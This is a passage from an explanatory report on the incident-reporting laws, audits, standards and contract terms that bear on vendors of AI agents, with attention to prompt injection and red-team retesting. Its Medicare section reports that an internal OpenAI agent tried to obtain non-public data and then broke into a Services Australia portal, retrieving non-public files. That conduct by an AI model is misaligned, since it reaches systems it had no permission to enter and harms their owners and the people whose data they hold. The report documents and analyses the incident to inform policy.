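| New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | A safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities |
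| US federal CIRCIA rule, not yet final | Operators of critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours | CISA |

The Cyber Resilience Act is the most relevant law for ordinary agent vendors because it applies regardless of model size. Its reporting duties cover products that were on sale before the duties took effect. But they apply to a flaw only once the maker has reliable evidence that an attacker has used it. A researcher's demonstration, such as the one that exposed credentials in three agents on GitHub, wouldn't trigger a report on its own.

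The act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to assess the security risks of each product, test it regularly, run a coordinated disclosure policy, fix vulnerabilities without delay, and publish information about those they have fixed. Conventional software firms already follow a similar cycle, but the act adds legal penalties. Most makers will be able to assess their own products, and the act doesn't give customers a right to a retest.

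The act may not cover hosted agents. It applies to "products with digital elements", which include software that a customer installs. It also covers remote processing if the maker is responsible for it and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. The mail connector that the lamp shop runs on its own machine is clearly a product, and the vendor's servers might count as part of it. If the shop used the agent only through a website, the agent would usually count as a cloud service instead. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, covers the security of cloud services, but it exempts most small companies. A small vendor with a purely hosted agent could therefore have no reporting duty under either law, even though its agent has the same access to customers' mail as an installed one.

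The EU AI Act puts its security duties on model developers. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, must carry out adversarial testing, protect the model and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. A vendor that rents such a model normally doesn't take on these duties, but the developer must tell it about the model's capabilities and limitations. The act defines serious incidents by outcomes such as death, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, so a stolen refund falls far short of the definition.

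The state laws apply to an even smaller group, because they concern models that take enormous amounts of computing power to train. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury or catastrophic risk. Neither state's law would apply if the lamp shop's vendor leaked its whole customer list.

Privacy law would apply to that leak. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British version, a company that handles personal data for another must report a breach to the other company without undue delay. The shop would then generally have 72 hours to tell the regulator. American states have their own breach laws. So the leak of order details is the one event in the shop's threat model that the vendor would clearly have to report to the shop. Privacy law doesn't cover a run of false refunds that exposes nobody's data, or a serious flaw that nobody has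 used yet.

The American federal rule on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure is late. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reports that Congress passed the underlying law in 2022 and that CISA had already missed one statutory deadline. CISA missed the September target too. On 10 November, Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule was still awaiting White House review.

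### Outside auditors at six companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The deadline implements a separate voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should measure. An auditor of internal controls might also confirm only that a company has a procedure for testing its agents, and not attack the agents as a red team would. The audits' value to customers will depend largely on whether the companies publish the results.

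The accord could still help small vendors indirectly, because their agents depend on models from some of these companies. A vendor could ask its model developer for the part of the audit that covers model changes and flaw reports. The accord is voluntary and gives the vendor no right to this material, so the vendor would need to put the request in its own contract with the developer.

### The Medicare portal

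An incident in June 2026 shows how these duties work when an agent harms someone who isn't a customer. OpenAI researchers had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

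| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and alert the national cyber security centre |
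| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government hadn't found any access to personal information either, but was still investigating.

Services Australia heard about the break-in 83 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days OpenAI didn't know about it, so a notice deadline couldn't have helped. Better monitoring might have, since the company found the incident only in a retrospective review of billions of runs. For the other 29 days, OpenAI failed to pass on what it already knew. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation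 was complete, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

None of the reporting laws described above appears to have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia promptly:

- The Cyber Resilience Act concerns flaws in the maker's own product. This flaw was in the portal, and the agent was an internal one. The act's reporting duties also took effect only on 11 September, a day after the email.
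- The EU AI Act and the state laws send reports to public authorities in Europe or the United States, and only for much graver harm.
- The CIRCIA rule isn't final, and it would put the duty on the organisation that suffered the attack. Services Australia couldn't have reported a break-in it didn't know about.
- Privacy law applies to personal data, and neither side found that the agent had accessed any.

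The standards do only slightly better. ETSI recommends but does not require that vendors support "affected entities" during and after an incident, and it sets no deadline. Its definition of the term is also unclear enough that a government agency might not qualify. The voluntary American practices, published a month after OpenAI's email, match the case closely. They cover significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take, and they include contacting affected parties and notifying government.

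Even those practices leave a gap for agent vendors. NIST, NSA and CISA treat an action that results from prompt injection as "instructed", because an attacker asked for it, so they wouldn't treat the injection as the primary cause of what they call a control incident. But if a stranger's email made the lamp shop's agent attack a courier's website, the courier would need the warning just as much as if the agent had acted without instructions.

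OpenAI's choice of channel also caused delay. Its email described a "security vulnerability" and went to the channel the public uses to report them, so staff treated it as a routine report. They took almost 36 hours to find it and four more days to confirm the flaw. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email. An organisation can reasonably take a few days over a report of a possible vulnerability, but a report of an actual intrusion should reach a person on duty within hours. A company in OpenAI's position should say in the first line that its agent gained access, telephone as well as write, and keep trying until someone answers.

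Albanese called the situation unacceptable, ordered a review, and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. The government plans AI legislation for 2027, which could close this gap by requiring a company to notify a system's owner within a fixed number of hours of learning that its agent had entered the system without permission. The deadline would apply even if the company hadn't finished investigating.

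### Turning the practices into contract terms

A contract is the most direct way for the lamp shop to get what the standards leave out. The shop can also strengthen a standard by copying ETSI's recommendation on independent testers into the contract, changing "should" to "shall", and adding a date. A contract wouldn't have helped Services Australia, which wasn't OpenAI's customer in this matter.

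The figures below are reasonable starting points for an agent that handles customers' data and money.

| Subject | Term the shop could ask for |
|---|---|
| Changes | 14 days' notice before the vendor changes the model, tools or default permissions. Same-day notice for emergency fixes. |
| Outside testing | An independent test every year and after each major change. The shop receives the scope, the exclusions and the number of serious findings still open. |
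| Test rights | The shop or its tester may make up to 1,000 attack attempts a month on a test account. The vendor obtains permission from its own suppliers. |
| Incident notice | Within 24 hours of credible evidence that someone has misused the shop's agent, by telephone and email to named contacts, with updates every three days. |
| Flaw notice | As soon as the shop can do something to protect itself, and within 45 days of the report in any case. |
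| Retest evidence | Within 10 working days of a repair: the versions tested, attempts and successes for each variant, and the result on the old version. |
| Logs | The vendor keeps records of tool calls for 12 months and gives the shop its own on request. |
| Remedy | The shop may disconnect the agent and stop paying until it receives an overdue notice or retest. |

The starting point of a notice period can matter more than its length. If the 24 hours begin when the vendor "confirms" an incident, the vendor can spend weeks investigating before it gives notice, without breaking the contract. If they begin when the vendor has "credible evidence" of an incident, the shop hears sooner but gets an occasional false alarm, which it can tolerate if the vendor labels early notices as preliminary.

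The Medicare timeline also supports keeping logs for a long time. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done. A vendor that deleted its records after 30 days might never have found such an incident, or might have found it but been unable to work out what the agent took.

An unlimited right to attack the agent in tests could disrupt the vendor's other customers, so the contract should specify the test account, the maximum number of attempts and when testing must stop. A cap of 1,000 attempts leaves room for a 300-trial retest, a control on the old version, and some repeats. The vendor can ask for a short delay before the shop shares the results, as with an outside tester's report, but it shouldn't be able to veto their release.

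For retests, the contract should require evidence rather than a guaranteed outcome. No honest vendor can guarantee that prompt injection will never succeed, and a vendor that signs such a guarantee either misunderstands the problem or expects never to pay for breaking it. A vendor can promise that its harness will block order details from going to the wrong address, because ordinary code does the blocking. For the model's behaviour, it can promise to run an agreed number of trials and report the counts, good or bad.

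The vendor can't give the shop 14 days' warning of a model change if its model developer may change the model without notice. An ETSI provision that operators shall tell end users before updating a model would help here. ETSI also recommends that developers offer previews and versioned interfaces, so that other companies can evaluate a change before it reaches them. A vendor should try to get matching terms from its suppliers, and tell customers which terms it couldn't get.

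The parties should also agree on who contacts any outsider the agent harms. If the shop's agent gets into a courier's system, the vendor has the logs but the shop deals with the courier, so each might wait for the other to report it. The courier has no contract with the vendor and may not be able to detect the intrusion, so the simplest term is that whichever party learns of it first tells the courier within 24 hours.

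A shop with four employees accepts a software company's contract without negotiating. Small customers will get these terms mainly if large buyers, governments or trade associations insist on them and vendors then find it easier to offer everyone the same contract. Until then, the shop can compare vendors' standard terms before buying, checking, for instance, whether they forbid security testing and whether they promise notice of anything beyond what the law requires.

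### Paperwork, ageing rules and costs

Vendors can often satisfy a checklist by producing documents. A vendor can meet ETSI's requirement for a disclosure policy by publishing one that excludes prompt injection, and it can file a threat model that none of its engineers has read. Conversely, the maker of the programming tool Cursor fixed a serious injection flaw even though its disclosure policy didn't mention AI. Neither ETSI nor ASD's ACSC offers figures showing that companies that follow their texts suffer fewer breaches, so buyers have to take the benefit partly on trust.

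Some documents are still worth having, because a finder needs an address to report a flaw to, and a customer can hold a vendor to a written promise. For the rest, the buyer should ask for evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work, such as the counts from a retest with a control. Tests can mislead too. The six agencies concede that gaps in current evaluation methods for agents make reliable validation "nearly impossible", which is a reason to ask how a vendor tested and to give less weight to a certificate without those details.

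Fixed rules also go out of date quickly. ETSI's provision on threat modelling gives three examples of AI-specific attacks: data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. All three concern training data, and none is among the main dangers to an agent that reads strangers' email. The standard's introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, but its provisions never mention AI agents, which were already on sale when ETSI adopted the standard in December 2025. NIST's slower process has a similar problem, because by the time its overlays for agents appear, vendors will have replaced the models that were current when NIST proposed them.

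This objection is much stronger against lists of attacks than against rules about process. ETSI's requirement to reconsider threats whenever a setting changes will still make sense as attacks change. The six agencies avoid much of the problem by telling organisations to use up-to-date catalogues. They name OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, which the maintainers can revise without waiting for a standards committee. A contract can do the same by requiring a threat model that covers the current edition of a named catalogue.

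The cost of compliance is the hardest objection to answer. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the moderate baseline from NIST's control catalogue in place, which is itself a substantial security programme. A large company probably has one, but a vendor with six employees would probably have to build it before starting on anything specific to AI. NIST has asked for alternatives to this assumption, so the final version may be easier for small firms to meet. Annual outside tests and round-the-clock incident contacts also cost a small vendor far more per customer. If large buyers insist on all of this, some small vendors will lose sales to bigger companies whose agents may be no safer.

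Small vendors shouldn't be exempt, because a stolen customer list does the same harm whoever sold the agent. Lawmakers and buyers can adjust how they enforce the rules and which practices they require first. The Cyber Resilience Act, for example, requires small companies to report but doesn't fine them for missing the 24-hour early warning. ETSI lets system operators weigh the cost of a control against the risk. A buyer can ask every vendor for the cheap practices, such as a grid of attack routes, a page for reporting flaws and direct tests of the harness, and require the expensive ones only for agents that can move money or read private data. A small vendor with a powerful agent would still face a large bill, which it could reduce by sharing a tester with similar vendors or giving the agent fewer permissions.
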